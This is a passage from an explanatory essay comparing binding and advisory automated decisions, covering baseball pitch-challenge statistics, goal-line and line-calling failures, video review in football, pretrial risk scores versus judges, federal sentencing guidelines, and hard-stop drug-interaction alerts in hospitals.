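| Catchers | | 59% |
| Batters | | 49% |
| Pitchers | | 40% |
| **Playoffs, first two rounds (25 games)** | 121 | 59% |
| Batters | 51 | 57% |

Players also challenged slightly more often in the playoffs, 4.8 times a game. But the batters' higher success rate may be luck, because with only 51 challenges, batters whose true rate was still 49% would fairly often reach 57% or more.

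Catchers have the best view of the strike zone, but some are much better than others at challenging calls. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81% of his challenges, the most of any catcher who made at least 75. He also made the first challenge to end a playoff game. Over the season, Cincinnati gained a net 16.8 runs from challenges and Cleveland lost 13.4, according to the league's statistics. Binding rulings on request therefore give the most help to teams that know when to ask for them.

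### Do players save challenges for the calls that matter?

A failed challenge has a cost, because the team may need it later. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation* puts that cost at 0.2 runs. If overturning a call is worth *v* runs and the player thinks he has a chance *p* of being right, he gains *pv* on average and loses 0.2 × (1 − *p*). He should challenge when

*p* > 0.2 / (0.2 + *v*)

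As with the gas company's threshold, the more a call matters, the less certain the player needs to be to challenge it. FanGraphs' *An Early, Nerdy Look At The Challenge System* works out *v* for a batter with nobody on base and two outs. Overturning the call on the first pitch is worth 0.03 runs, so the player should be 87% sure. With three balls and two strikes, overturning the call is worth 0.23 runs, so 47% is enough.

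Baseball-Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* breaks down challenges by situation for the season up to mid-June, which lets us see how players behaved.

| Innings | Share of challenges | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 27% | 59% |
| 4 to 6 | 32% | 55% |
| 7 to 9 | 38% | 48% |
| Extra innings | 2% | 43% |

Players saved some challenges for late in the game. The ninth inning had 13% of all challenges, even though the home team often doesn't bat in it. But a late challenge isn't always an important one, since the ninth inning of a 9–1 game hardly matters. Baseball-Reference scores the importance of each situation from the inning, score, outs and runners, with 1.0 as the average. The most important situations (2.5 or above) had 8% of challenges, and situations below 1.0 had 59%. By a common rule of thumb, about 60% of all situations in baseball are below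 1.0, so by this measure players hardly favoured important moments.

Players paid more attention to the count. In earlier minor-league games, they challenged 1.6% of first-pitch calls and 8% of calls with three balls and two strikes. Even so, players seem to have wasted challenges on first pitches in 2026. First pitches accounted for 22% of all challenges, and the machine overturned 59% of those calls. At that success rate, a challenge breaks even only if the call is worth about 0.14 runs, but a first-pitch call is worth about 0.07 on average. The challenges made sense only if players picked first pitches worth about twice the average.

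With three balls and two strikes, the machine overturned just 38% of challenged calls. But an average call at that count is worth about 0.73 runs, so a player needs to be only about 22% sure the call was wrong to justify a challenge. Players may well have challenged too few of these calls.

Baseball Nerd (2026), a blog that studied the first six weeks, found that batters challenged more and succeeded less as the stakes rose, while catchers held steady. The blog concluded that batters "cannot stop themselves". Emotion may contribute, but a sensible batter would also accept a lower success rate when more depended on the call. He should also use spare challenges more freely near the end, because unused ones are worth nothing after the game. Up to mid-June, the success rate in the ninth inning was 36% for teams with two challenges left and 46% for teams with one.

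### The calls nobody challenged

Most wrong ball-strike calls still stand, even with challenges. According to FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update*, umpires got a record 92.83% of calls right in 2025, the last season before challenges. Called Third, an independent statistics site, counts about 11 mistakes a game, with 6.3 strikes called balls and 4.6 balls called strikes. Challenges corrected 2.3 calls a game in 2026, which by Called Third's count left nearly four-fifths of the mistakes uncorrected.

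This is less bad than it sounds, because few of those calls matter much. Archsmith and colleagues' figures imply that only one or two calls a game change a team's chance of winning by eight percentage points or more. If umpires get 7% of these wrong, they make such a mistake about once every 7 to 14 games. Two challenges per team would be plenty to catch these mistakes if players always noticed them and had a challenge left.

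Players often don't notice a wrong call, or don't dare to challenge it. In a June game between Arizona and Tampa Bay, the umpire called a ball on a pitch that had just touched the strike zone. A challenge would have put the batter, Junior Caminero, out. Arizona's catcher let the call stand, and Caminero hit a later pitch for a three-run home run. Arizona had told its players not to challenge in the first five innings unless they were certain. By early July its success rate on challenges was the third-best in the league, but no team had made fewer. A team can keep its success rate high by letting wrong calls stand when it isn't certain.

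According to Baseball Savant, catchers gained 40% of the runs over the whole season that they would have gained if they had challenged every wrong call against them while their team had a challenge left. Jonah Heim, the best catcher by the site's measure, gained 53%.

A team can also run out of challenges. Seattle's Randy Arozarena once lost both of his team's challenges in one at-bat in the first inning, so the team could not challenge a bad call in the ninth. The league could reserve one challenge for the last innings, as it already does for extra innings. That would make the machine available when mistakes tend to matter most, though it would leave more early mistakes uncorrected.

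### When a binding machine stays silent

Goal-line technology avoids the problem of whom to trust with a challenge. Seven cameras cover each goal, and if the whole ball crosses the line, the referee's watch signals a goal within a second. The system's ruling is binding, but it covers only whether the ball crossed the line, not fouls or throw-ins. That can decide a match, since teams often score once or not at all.

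On 17 June 2020, Aston Villa's goalkeeper caught a Sheffield United free kick and carried the ball over his own line. The goalkeeper, a defender and the goalpost hid the ball from all seven cameras. The referee's watch gave no signal, so he let play continue, and the match ended 0–0. Hawk-Eye, which ran the goal-line system, apologised and said that nothing similar had happened in more than 9,000 matches.

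The officials could have corrected the mistake, because the rules allowed the video official to check the incident and television replays clearly showed the goal. He didn't step in, and the referees' organisation later explained this partly by the missing signal. The watch gives no signal when the ball hasn't crossed the line, and none when the cameras can't see it. After years of reliable service, officials had learned to take silence as "no goal". With a separate signal for "view blocked", they would have known to check for themselves.

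That mistake was serious by the standards of sport. Villa avoided relegation from the Premier League by one point. If they had lost that match 1–0 and every other result had been the same, they would have gone down instead of Bournemouth.

Wimbledon had a similar failure in July 2025, in a fourth-round match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal. An operator had switched off ball tracking on part of the court by mistake, and it stayed off for a game, during which the system missed three calls. The umpire made two of them himself, without knowing that the system was off. On the third, with Pavlyuchenkova one point from winning the game, Kartal hit a ball long and neither the system nor the umpire called it out.

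The umpire stopped play and telephoned the control room. He had the authority to call the ball out, but he had the players repeat the point, as the rules required if he couldn't tell where the ball had landed. Television replays showed it well out. Pavlyuchenkova lost the repeated point and the game, but won the match. Wimbledon apologised and removed the operators' ability to switch off tracking by hand.

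In both cases a person could have corrected the machine but wasn't ready to. Researchers find this complacency in people who supervise reliable automation, and Wimbledon had also removed the line judges who would normally have seen the ball when it changed systems. The two failures show that a binding system should make it obvious when it has stopped working, and that officials need a rule for what to do next. They don't show that officials would do better alone, since a referee 30 metres away misses far more than one goal in 9,000 matches.

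### Why video review settles offside but not intent

In football, the referee makes the final decision after a video review. A video official checks goals, penalties, straight red cards and cases of mistaken identity and, from the 2026 World Cup, red cards that follow a clearly wrong second yellow. If the video official sees a "clear and obvious error", he recommends a change. The referee can look at a pitchside screen before deciding, though he usually accepts measured facts such as offside without looking.

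The Premier League says video review has raised the share of correct major decisions from 82% to 96%. A panel of mostly former players and coaches counts the remaining errors. It found 31 in the 2023–24 season and 18, or about one in every 21 matches, in 2024–25. By February 2024, the panel had judged 57 interventions correct and three wrong, and had found 17 cases in which the video official should have intervened but didn't. Missed interventions outnumbered wrong ones by almost six to one, as we would expect when officials must leave a decision alone unless it is clearly wrong.

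Offside suits tracking technology because it depends mostly on position. An attacker is in an offside position if any part of his body that can score is beyond both the ball and the second-last defender when a teammate plays the ball. Early video review was less precise than it looked, because at 50 frames a second, a player running at eight metres a second moves 16 centimetres between frames. Choosing the wrong frame could reverse a close decision. Newer systems track players' limbs automatically and leave the video official fewer choices, but he still has to judge whether a player in an offside position interfered with play.

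There is no such measurement for whether a defender meant to handle the ball or tackled with excessive force. Replays show more angles, but two experienced referees can watch all of them and still disagree. The league's panel settles these cases by vote, so an "error" in its count sometimes means only that most members would have decided differently.

Replays can even mislead, because slow motion can make a quick tackle look deliberate. In an experiment published in 2018, Jochim Spitz and colleagues showed 88 elite referees a set of fouls at normal speed or in slow motion. The referees were about equally accurate at judging whether there had been a foul, but they chose harsher punishments in slow motion.

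Good measurement doesn't help if people misreport it. In September 2023, Liverpool's Luis Díaz scored at Tottenham and the on-field officials wrongly ruled him offside. The video official saw that Díaz was onside. But he thought the referee had given the goal, so he announced that the check was complete, and the referee restarted play with a free kick. The video team realised its mistake within seconds. It didn't stop the match because the rules forbid going back after a restart, and Liverpool lost 2–1.

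The second game of baseball's 2026 World Series ended 5–4 on a disputed call, with a runner on third base. Tampa Bay's Yandy Díaz had tried to stop his bat partway, but the umpires ruled that he had swung at the last pitch, as FanSided's *Yandy Diaz's game-ending check swing is a launching point* (2026) recounts. Players can challenge where a pitch went but not whether a batter swung, so his team could not appeal the call to the machine.

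The league is considering challenges for these half-swings too. It has tested a version in the minor leagues that counts a swing once the bat passes a set angle. Reviewing the Brew's *Ending to Brewers' Game 2 World Series win shines spotlight on pitfalls* (2026) argues that the system may need changes first, based on how it assessed Díaz's swing. Cameras can measure the angle of a bat very precisely, but the league has to decide which angle counts as a swing.

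## Do judges correct risk scores or add errors?

Many American judges see a risk score when they decide whether to jail someone before trial, and they are free to ignore it. People who want machine authority to shrink as the stakes rise expect judges to catch the score's mistakes in serious cases, while those who want it to grow expect judges to add more errors than they correct.

### How a risk score is made

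Most of these scores are simple enough to work out on paper. Researchers study old cases in which courts released the defendant, look for facts that were more common among people who later got into trouble, and give each fact a number of points. A clerk can then add up the points for a new defendant.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied a large city in the mid-Atlantic US that introduced such scores in the mid-2000s. The city's formula counted facts such as age at first arrest, earlier convictions, pending charges and parole status. It gave up to 30 points for the risk of a new arrest and converted them to a score from 1 to 6. A separate score covered the risk of missing a court date. The system recommended detention for defendants who scored 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of the total, and release for the rest, in most cases with regular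 check-ins.

The recommendation adds a judgement to the prediction. Records may show that 30% of people with a certain score get into trouble, but somebody has to decide whether a 30% risk is enough to justify jailing them. The records also count arrests rather than crimes, so a score may overstate the risk for people whom the police watch closely.

### The outcome nobody sees

Court records alone can't show whether a judge or a risk score is more accurate, because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

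Suppose 100 defendants have the same low risk score. A judge jails 20 of them for reasons the score doesn't cover, and 8 of the 80 she releases commit a new crime. If half of the jailed defendants would also have done so, the true rate for this score is 18%, and she picked out an unusually risky group. If none of them would have, the true rate is 8%, and jailing them prevented no crimes. The records are the same in both cases. A researcher who assumes that jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same score is therefore assuming that the judge knew nothing useful, which is the point in dispute.

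### Sixty-two judges in one city

Angelova and colleagues got around this problem by using the element of chance in which judge a defendant faced. That depended on who was working that shift, so judges on comparable shifts saw similar people. Yet some judges released little more than 70% of them and others more than 95%. Few outcomes are missing for the most lenient judges, because they released almost everyone. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who committed "misconduct", meaning a new arrest or a missed court date, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They estimated that 14.7% of defendants would have committed misconduct if judges had released everyone. They then repeated the calculation for people below each possible risk score to estimate the misconduct rate under a rule that released only those people.

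The researchers then compared each judge with a rule that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest risk scores. If a judge released 85% of defendants, for instance, the rule released the 85% with the lowest scores. Because the release rates matched, the comparison measured how well judges told risky defendants from safe ones, not how strict they were.

The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. For an estimated 90% of the judges, the people they released had a higher rate of misconduct than if the score alone had decided whom to release. The average gap was 2.4 percentage points, and the misconduct rate was about 16%. Dawes, Faust and Meehl had described the same pattern in clinicians, who thought they saw more exceptions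 to a formula's predictions than there were.

Angelova and colleagues also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. That estimate ranges from 41% to 92% under other reasonable statistical methods, while the share of judges who did worse than the risk score stays between 87% and 98%.

The estimate behind the 69% also implies, oddly, that only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released. Judges released 83% of defendants, 15.9% of whom committed misconduct, and the estimate puts the overall rate at 14.7%. But about two-fifths of the jailed defendants had the top score, and 29% of released people with that score committed misconduct. At that rate, the top scorers alone would bring the figure for jailed defendants to 12%. Judges may have jailed the safer people in this group, but a small error in the trend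 line would also explain the low figure. If the true overall rate were 16.5%, which is within the margin of error, about 19% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct. The comparison with the score depends less on guesses about jailed defendants, because judges released 88% of the people whom the score rated as safe enough to release.

The study's appendix allows a rough check on whether judges do better when more is at stake.

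| | Judges worse than the score | Judges worse than chance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases, any misconduct | 90% | 69% |
| All cases, counting only violent new crime | 94% | 92% |
| Defendants facing a felony charge | 78% | 14% |
| Defendants facing lesser charges | 81% | 80% |

In felony cases, few judges did worse than chance, so most seem to have known something about who was dangerous, but they still did worse than the score. The seriousness of a charge is also different from the seriousness of a mistake, and counting only violent new crimes did not make the judges look any better than they did overall. The percentages don't show how large the gaps were, so we can't tell from them whether overrides do the most harm in the most serious cases.

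About 10% of the judges beat the score. The more skilled judges overrode it about as often as the others and used the facts in the formula in much the same way. The difference seems to come from how they used other facts. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the more skilled ones put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled ones put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The less skilled judges also overreacted after a hearing about someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the more skilled judges' rate didn't change.

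Judges' results in the first half of the period predicted their results in the second half fairly well, so the differences between judges aren't just luck. Making the score binding would therefore improve on most judges' decisions but worsen those of a few. A court could let only its best judges override the score, but they would be hard to identify. Former police officers were less likely to be in the better group, but experience and a law degree didn't predict skill, and the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to rely on.

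According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is a minimum, so it doesn't contradict the 90% figure, but it is a reason not to assume that judges in every city are like those Angelova and colleagues studied.

### One judge in Wisconsin

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that seems to point the other way. The county used the Public Safety Assessment, which draws on age and nine facts about a person's criminal history. It rates the risk of a missed court date and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and it flags a raised risk of violent crime. Local rules turn these ratings into a recommendation for the judge, who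 can release the person on a signed promise to return or set cash bail, which the person must deposit to get out. For 30 months from mid-2017, clerks gave the judge the score and recommendation only if the case number was even.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases. A single judge held all the hearings and went against just over 30% of the recommendations. Seeing a recommendation made the judge about six percentage points more likely to agree with it, but made no clear difference to how often the judge was wrong. In each half of the trial, 705 people went free on a signed promise.

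Random assignment helps with the missing outcomes. Suppose that 70 of every 100 people would stay out of trouble if released without bail. Because chance formed the two groups, that number should be about the same in both. If the judge releases 57 of these people without the score and 60 with it, needless bail falls from 13 people to 10. The difference would still be three if the true number were 75, so the researchers don't need to know the true number.

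Nobody used the score alone to decide cases, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how its results would have compared with the judge's. Following the score alone would still clearly have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it. There was no clear difference in how many future offenders would have been missed. Llama 3, an older language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts to decide from.

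These results clearly favor the judge over the algorithm only if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime. Many people would consider the release worse, at least if the crime were an assault, and for them the data don't show whether the judge or the algorithm does better. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that James Greiner, one of the researchers, thought the designers had made the algorithm too harsh, and that he and his colleague Kosuke Imai argued that recalibration could fix it.

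Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best way to divide cases between the judge and the score. Their best rule followed the score only for people with fairly high ratings and a flag for violence, and left everyone else to the judge. This rule, which came from the data rather than from theory, gives the machine more authority as the stakes rise. But it is weak support for that approach, because the researchers could be confident of a gain of only 0.4 percentage points.

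The full trial had similar results. In a summary of its final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) found that the score changed some decisions. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% were released on a promise when the score was available, compared with 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of all the people in the group with scores committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the group without, and time spent in jail didn't change either. One likely reason is that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people, as the researchers estimated, so even perfect advice about bail could prevent little crime.

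### How both results can be true

Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the score at the same release rate, so they tested how well each ranked people by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the score's actual recommendations, which also depend on its cut-off. A score can rank people better than a judge and still lead to worse decisions if its cut-off is too strict. In this invented example, 20 of 100 defendants would offend if released.

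| Who decides | Jailed | Jailed needlessly | Released, then offend | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 14 | 14 | 28 |
| Score, jailing as many people as the judge | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Score with a strict cut-off | 40 | 27 | 7 | 34 |

At equal release rates, the score makes 24 errors and the judge makes 28. With its strict cut-off, the score makes 34. Moving the cut-off would fix this without giving the judge the last word. But the strict score misses only half as many offenders as the judge, so anyone who thinks a missed offender is more than about twice as bad as a needless detention would prefer the strict score to the judge.

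The two scores also differed in quality. The mid-Atlantic city had built its own score and updated it several times. That score ranked defendants almost as well as a machine-learning model. In Dane County, people with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than people with low scores.

The judges also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes. The Dane County judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes described the person's job, family and ties to the area. This fits the argument that judges can improve on a risk score when they know facts it leaves out, though neither study tested whether such facts explain why the results differed.

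One judge is also a very small sample. If a tenth of judges can beat a good score, and presumably more can beat a poor one, Dane County may have had a good judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) also raises the possibility that a judge who sees a score in only half of the cases will stick to one routine for all of them. The same judge might rely on the score more if it came with every case, so the trial may understate the effect of adopting it.

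To find out whether its judges correct risk scores or add errors, a court would have to test its own score against its own judges at more than one cut-off, rather than pick whichever study it prefers.

### What a score does to the person who reads it

A risk score gives a judge information that the judge can use well or badly. It may also change how much the judge cares about risk.

Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested this on 2,140 Americans recruited online. Some participants considered whether to release defendants before trial, and others considered applications for government home-improvement loans. In each setting, some people estimated the risk and others made the decision, and only some people in each group saw a risk score. The researchers didn't ask anyone to do both because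 estimating risk would itself have made people think about it more when deciding.

In the pretrial setting, the score made people's estimates somewhat more accurate and made their decisions depend more heavily on risk. Seeing the score made people 6.3 percentage points less likely to detain a defendant they thought had a 30% chance of misconduct, and 8.7 points more likely to detain one they put at 60%. Detention fell overall, but more for white defendants than for Black defendants. Green and Chen estimate that the change in how people weighed risk widened the gap by 1.9 points.

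For loans, seeing the score cut people's average estimate of the risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%, and the lower estimates were more accurate. The participants should then have approved many more loans, but the rejection rate barely changed, from 22.1% to 23.1%, because they had become less willing to accept the remaining risk. In terms of the gas company's threshold, the score improved their estimate of *p*, but they also acted as though *k* had risen, although nobody had told them that defaults were any worse.

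These participants were lay people who were not deciding real cases. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied actual bail judges, who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%, beyond any effect of the prediction behind it. The results fit the idea that a recommendation changes the consequences of a mistake for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it in their defense.

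This matters for the tennis comparison because, if fear of a visible mistake makes judges too strict, advice to release may partly correct that without binding anyone. Whoever sets the cut-off of an advisory score is also making policy, because moving the cut-off will change some judges' decisions.

### Virginia's advice on lesser crimes

In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. At sentencing, judges also weigh other factors, such as how blameworthy the person is, so a score that predicts reoffending measures only part of what they consider.

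Virginia abolished parole in 1994, which meant longer prison stays for violent offenders. *Assessing Risk*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, recounts how the state adopted a risk score to make room by keeping some nonviolent offenders out of prison. The score identifies people who might safely receive a lighter sanction, and the judge may ignore it. It gives no advice on violent crimes, so the machine's authority goes from small to none as the stakes rise.

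*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment from the use of the score. A 2019 version of the study reported that judges did respond to the score, giving longer sentences than before to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, though they seemed to use the scores less over time.

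Judges departed from the advice in a consistent way, particularly by being lenient towards young defendants, which suggests that they were pursuing other aims. Young people reoffend more often, so this leniency was a mistake by the score's measure. But courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. A binding score would have prevented more of these departures by making judges drop an aim that many of them think the law requires.

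Virginia also has a score for sex offenders, which can only raise the recommended sentence. Stevenson and Doleac explain in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that it raises the top of the recommended range by up to 300%. After the state adopted the score, sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, as expected, but sentences for rape fell. An advisory score can evidently have effects in severe cases that its designers didn't intend.

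### When a sentencing formula stopped binding

Since 1987, American federal judges have used sentencing guidelines from a national commission, which were first binding and later advisory. The guidelines rate the seriousness of the crime from 1 to 43, adding points for factors such as using a gun and deducting them for accepting responsibility. They also place the person's criminal record in one of six categories. A grid combines the two ratings to give a sentencing range, such as 63 to 78 months for a level 26 crime and little or no record. Like a risk score, the guidelines turn a fixed list of facts into an answer, though they don't forecast reoffending and can be applied without a computer. We can therefore use them to see what happens when such an answer stops being binding.

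Judges generally had to stay within the range until January 2005, when the Supreme Court decided *United States v. Booker*. The Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they raised sentences based on facts found by judges rather than juries. To fix this, it made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate and consider the range, but they may sentence outside it.

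Differences between judges had narrowed when the guidelines took effect. James Anderson, Jeffrey Kling and Kate Stith (1999) compared federal judges who drew their cases from the same pool. Just before the guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. In the early years of the guidelines, they differed by about 11%, or 3.9 months.

The differences between judges grew again after *Booker*. Crystal Yang examined nearly 400,000 defendants and reported in 2014 that the differences had doubled. When the guidelines were binding, a relatively harsh judge gave sentences about 2.8 months longer than an average judge did. Ryan Scott (2010) looked at cases without a mandatory minimum in Boston's federal court and found that after *Booker*, the three most lenient judges gave average sentences of 25.5 months or less, while the two harshest gave averages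 of at least 51.4 months.

Average sentences changed much less. The Sentencing Commission reported in 2006 that sentences were about as severe as before and slightly longer on average. Judges moved away from the ranges only gradually. The share of sentences within the range fell from about seven in ten shortly before the ruling to a little over half by 2011, partly because prosecutors asked for reductions. Sentences continued to follow the guidelines closely in drug-trafficking and firearms cases, but increasingly departed from them in fraud and child pornography cases.

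The earlier change from free judgement to a binding formula came with a much larger shift. The commission estimated that a typical federal offender sentenced in 1984 would serve just under 25 months, and one sentenced in 2002 almost 50. Congress also abolished parole and passed mandatory minimum sentences in the 1980s, so the guidelines explain only part of the increase.

### Consistent and wrong

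Agreement between judges is worth something in itself, since a person's years in prison shouldn't depend on which judge was free that morning. It doesn't show that the sentences are right. Suppose the right sentence for a crime is 40 months, one judge gives 30, another gives 50, and a binding formula gives 60 every time. The formula removes all disagreement, but it is wrong by 20 months in every case, while each judge is wrong by 10. In general,

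average squared error = (average error)² + variance

The two judges' mean squared error is 100, all from variance, while the formula's is 400, all from bias. A binding formula reduces the variance, but it reduces the total error only if its designers set its answer close enough to the correct one.

The federal guidelines had a flaw of this kind. For about two decades, they treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine, following a ratio that Congress had written into law in 1986. The commission tried to drop the ratio in 1995, but Congress rejected the change. While the guidelines were binding, judges who thought the ratio unjust had to apply it anyway. In 2007 the Supreme Court confirmed in *Kimbrough v. United States* that judges could depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the ratio. Some judges surely used this freedom badly, but the binding guidelines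 had repeated the same mistake in every federal courtroom.

A binding formula may also shift discretion from judges to prosecutors, who choose the charges that largely determine the sentencing range. Yang found that prosecutors charged mandatory minimums in some eligible cases but not others, and that their choices seemed to depend on which judge would sentence the defendant.

### The gravest sentences

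In the *Loomis* ruling of 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court tried to keep risk scores away from the most serious questions. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to lesser charges, and the judge, who mentioned his high COMPAS scores, sent him to prison for six years. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence and set out what a score may be used for:

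- A judge may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help decide whether someone can live safely under supervision, and to set the conditions of that supervision.
- A judge may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and must give other reasons that would support the sentence without it.

These uses are hard to tell apart. A judge who imprisons people with high scores but not similar people with low scores has used the score to decide who goes to prison. Judges can also easily meet the requirement to give other reasons, since a serious case nearly always has some.

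Nobody has good evidence on whether the court drew the line in the right place. Serious violence is too rare for a trial the size of Dane County's to detect a modest effect on it. In the cases that Imai and colleagues analysed, 60 of the 948 people in the group with scores committed a new violent crime, compared with 49 of the 943 in the group without, a difference that could easily be chance. A trial would need more than 11,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a fall of one-fifth in violent crime, and Dane County's had fewer than 5,000.

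Long sentences are even harder to study. A 25-year-old sentenced to 30 years may not be released until his fifties, when most people are much less likely to offend. His behaviour then is weak evidence of what he would have done if released after five years. Researchers can compare similar people who happened to get harsher or more lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail, but only if some judges release such people early, and few do for the worst crimes. If a prisoner dies while serving a life sentence, researchers have no outcome to check the judge's decision or the risk score against.

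## What happens when a doctor cannot dismiss the machine's warning?

American judges may ignore a risk score, so the studies of bail mostly show what people do with a machine's advice. But some hospitals have tried prescribing software that blocks orders it classes as dangerous, and researchers have measured how this changes what doctors prescribe. In one trial, they also checked whether the blocks had harmed patients.

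When a doctor selects a drug, the software looks up the patient's other drugs, allergies and laboratory results. It then searches a database of drug pairs that are risky together, each graded by severity, and shows a warning if it finds a match. The hospital decides in advance which warnings a doctor can click past.

### Why doctors dismiss most warnings

At one urban medical centre, a quarter of all medication orders set off at least one warning, and clinicians accepted only about one warning in 20. Many of the warnings they didn't accept were probably not worth accepting. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, researchers judged that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. For the other ten, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert didn't matter for that patient.

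A doctor who dismissed all eleven warnings would be right about 91% of the time but would miss the one that mattered. *Alert fatigue* is the habit of dismissing warnings without reading them because there are so many. It does the most damage when a rare, serious warning looks like all the others.

A hospital could show only the serious warnings, but experts don't agree on which those are. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* ran the same 130 prescriptions through several databases. One listed 343 "major" interactions and another listed 64, although the second found more interactions overall. If a hospital put a hard stop on every major interaction, its choice of database could change the number of blocks more than fivefold.

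### Stronger powers for graver warnings

Some hospitals use an increasing-authority design, in which the software restricts the doctor more as the danger rises. It blocks orders for the most dangerous drug pairs. A moderate warning interrupts the doctor, who must give a reason to continue, and a mild one appears on the screen without interrupting.

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared a hospital that graded its warnings this way with one that didn't. The table shows how often clinicians complied.

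| Grade of warning | Hospital with graded warnings | Hospital without |
|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% (hard stop) | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 10% |

The 100% acceptance rate is less impressive than it looks, because nobody could refuse. The moderate warnings are more informative because clinicians at both hospitals could dismiss them. They were accepted nearly three times as often at the hospital where the software graded warnings. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a lecture slide by Paterno's co-author Tejal Gandhi, suggests that clinicians there had less alert fatigue because fewer warnings interrupted them. The two hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

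Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later made the opposite change. Its old outpatient software gave some warnings more power than others, but in 2015 the hospital moved to a commercial system in which every interaction warning interrupted the doctor and none was a hard stop. Interruptions rose from about 2 to 11 per 100 orders. Acceptance of the most severe warnings fell from 100% to 8.4%, and of moderate ones from 29.3% to 7.5%.

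The hospital then switched off the mildest warnings, which halved the interruptions, but doctors' acceptance of the most severe warnings rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. So the number of warnings can't be the whole explanation. The new system also showed its warnings late, when the doctor was signing the orders, and let the doctor dismiss a whole batch with one click.

These studies counted a cancelled order as a success whether or not the patient needed the drug. They show that a hard stop changes what doctors order, but not that it makes patients safer.

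### A block on one pair of drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Patients who take it with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic sold as Bactrim, are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom of the University of Pennsylvania considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, which made the pair a good candidate for a warning that doctors could not dismiss.

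In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. HealthExec's *AIM Feature* describes what happened when someone in the first group ordered one of these drugs for a patient on the other, or ordered both together. A window announced that the system could not process the order. The clinician could get past it in two ways:

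- state in the order that the antibiotic was to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems
- telephone a pharmacist

The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop". In the second group, the hospitals kept their existing practice of having a pharmacist phone the prescriber about the combination.

The block had a large effect on orders. Clinicians in the first group met it 194 times and didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57.2% of those cases, compared with 13.5% of 148 cases in the second group.

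The university's ethics board at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so likely to work that withholding it from the second group would be unethical. It allowed the trial on condition that the researchers watched for harm and stopped if they found any. After six months, they had found four patients in the first group whose treatment the block had delayed. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, for up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The board ended the trial early. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, says the delays harmed none of the four.

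### How one block can cause a different serious error

About 300 patients a year at these hospitals receive both drugs, and for some of them, including some people with HIV, the combination is the right treatment. Blocking the combination protects other patients from bleeding but may leave these patients with an untreated infection or a clot.

Withholding a drug can be as dangerous as giving it, so a prescribing block often has no safe default, unlike the F-16's automatic pull-up.

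By a rough calculation, clinicians facing the block would have dropped about 85 fewer orders if they had reordered as often as the second group did. The block therefore stopped about 21 extra orders for each of the four patients whose treatment it delayed. If one such delay in ten leads to a disaster as bad as a serious bleed, the four delays would cause an average of 0.4 such disasters. The block would then do more good than harm if more than about 0.5% of those 85 orders would have caused a serious bleed. If every delay led to disaster, the threshold would be almost 5%.

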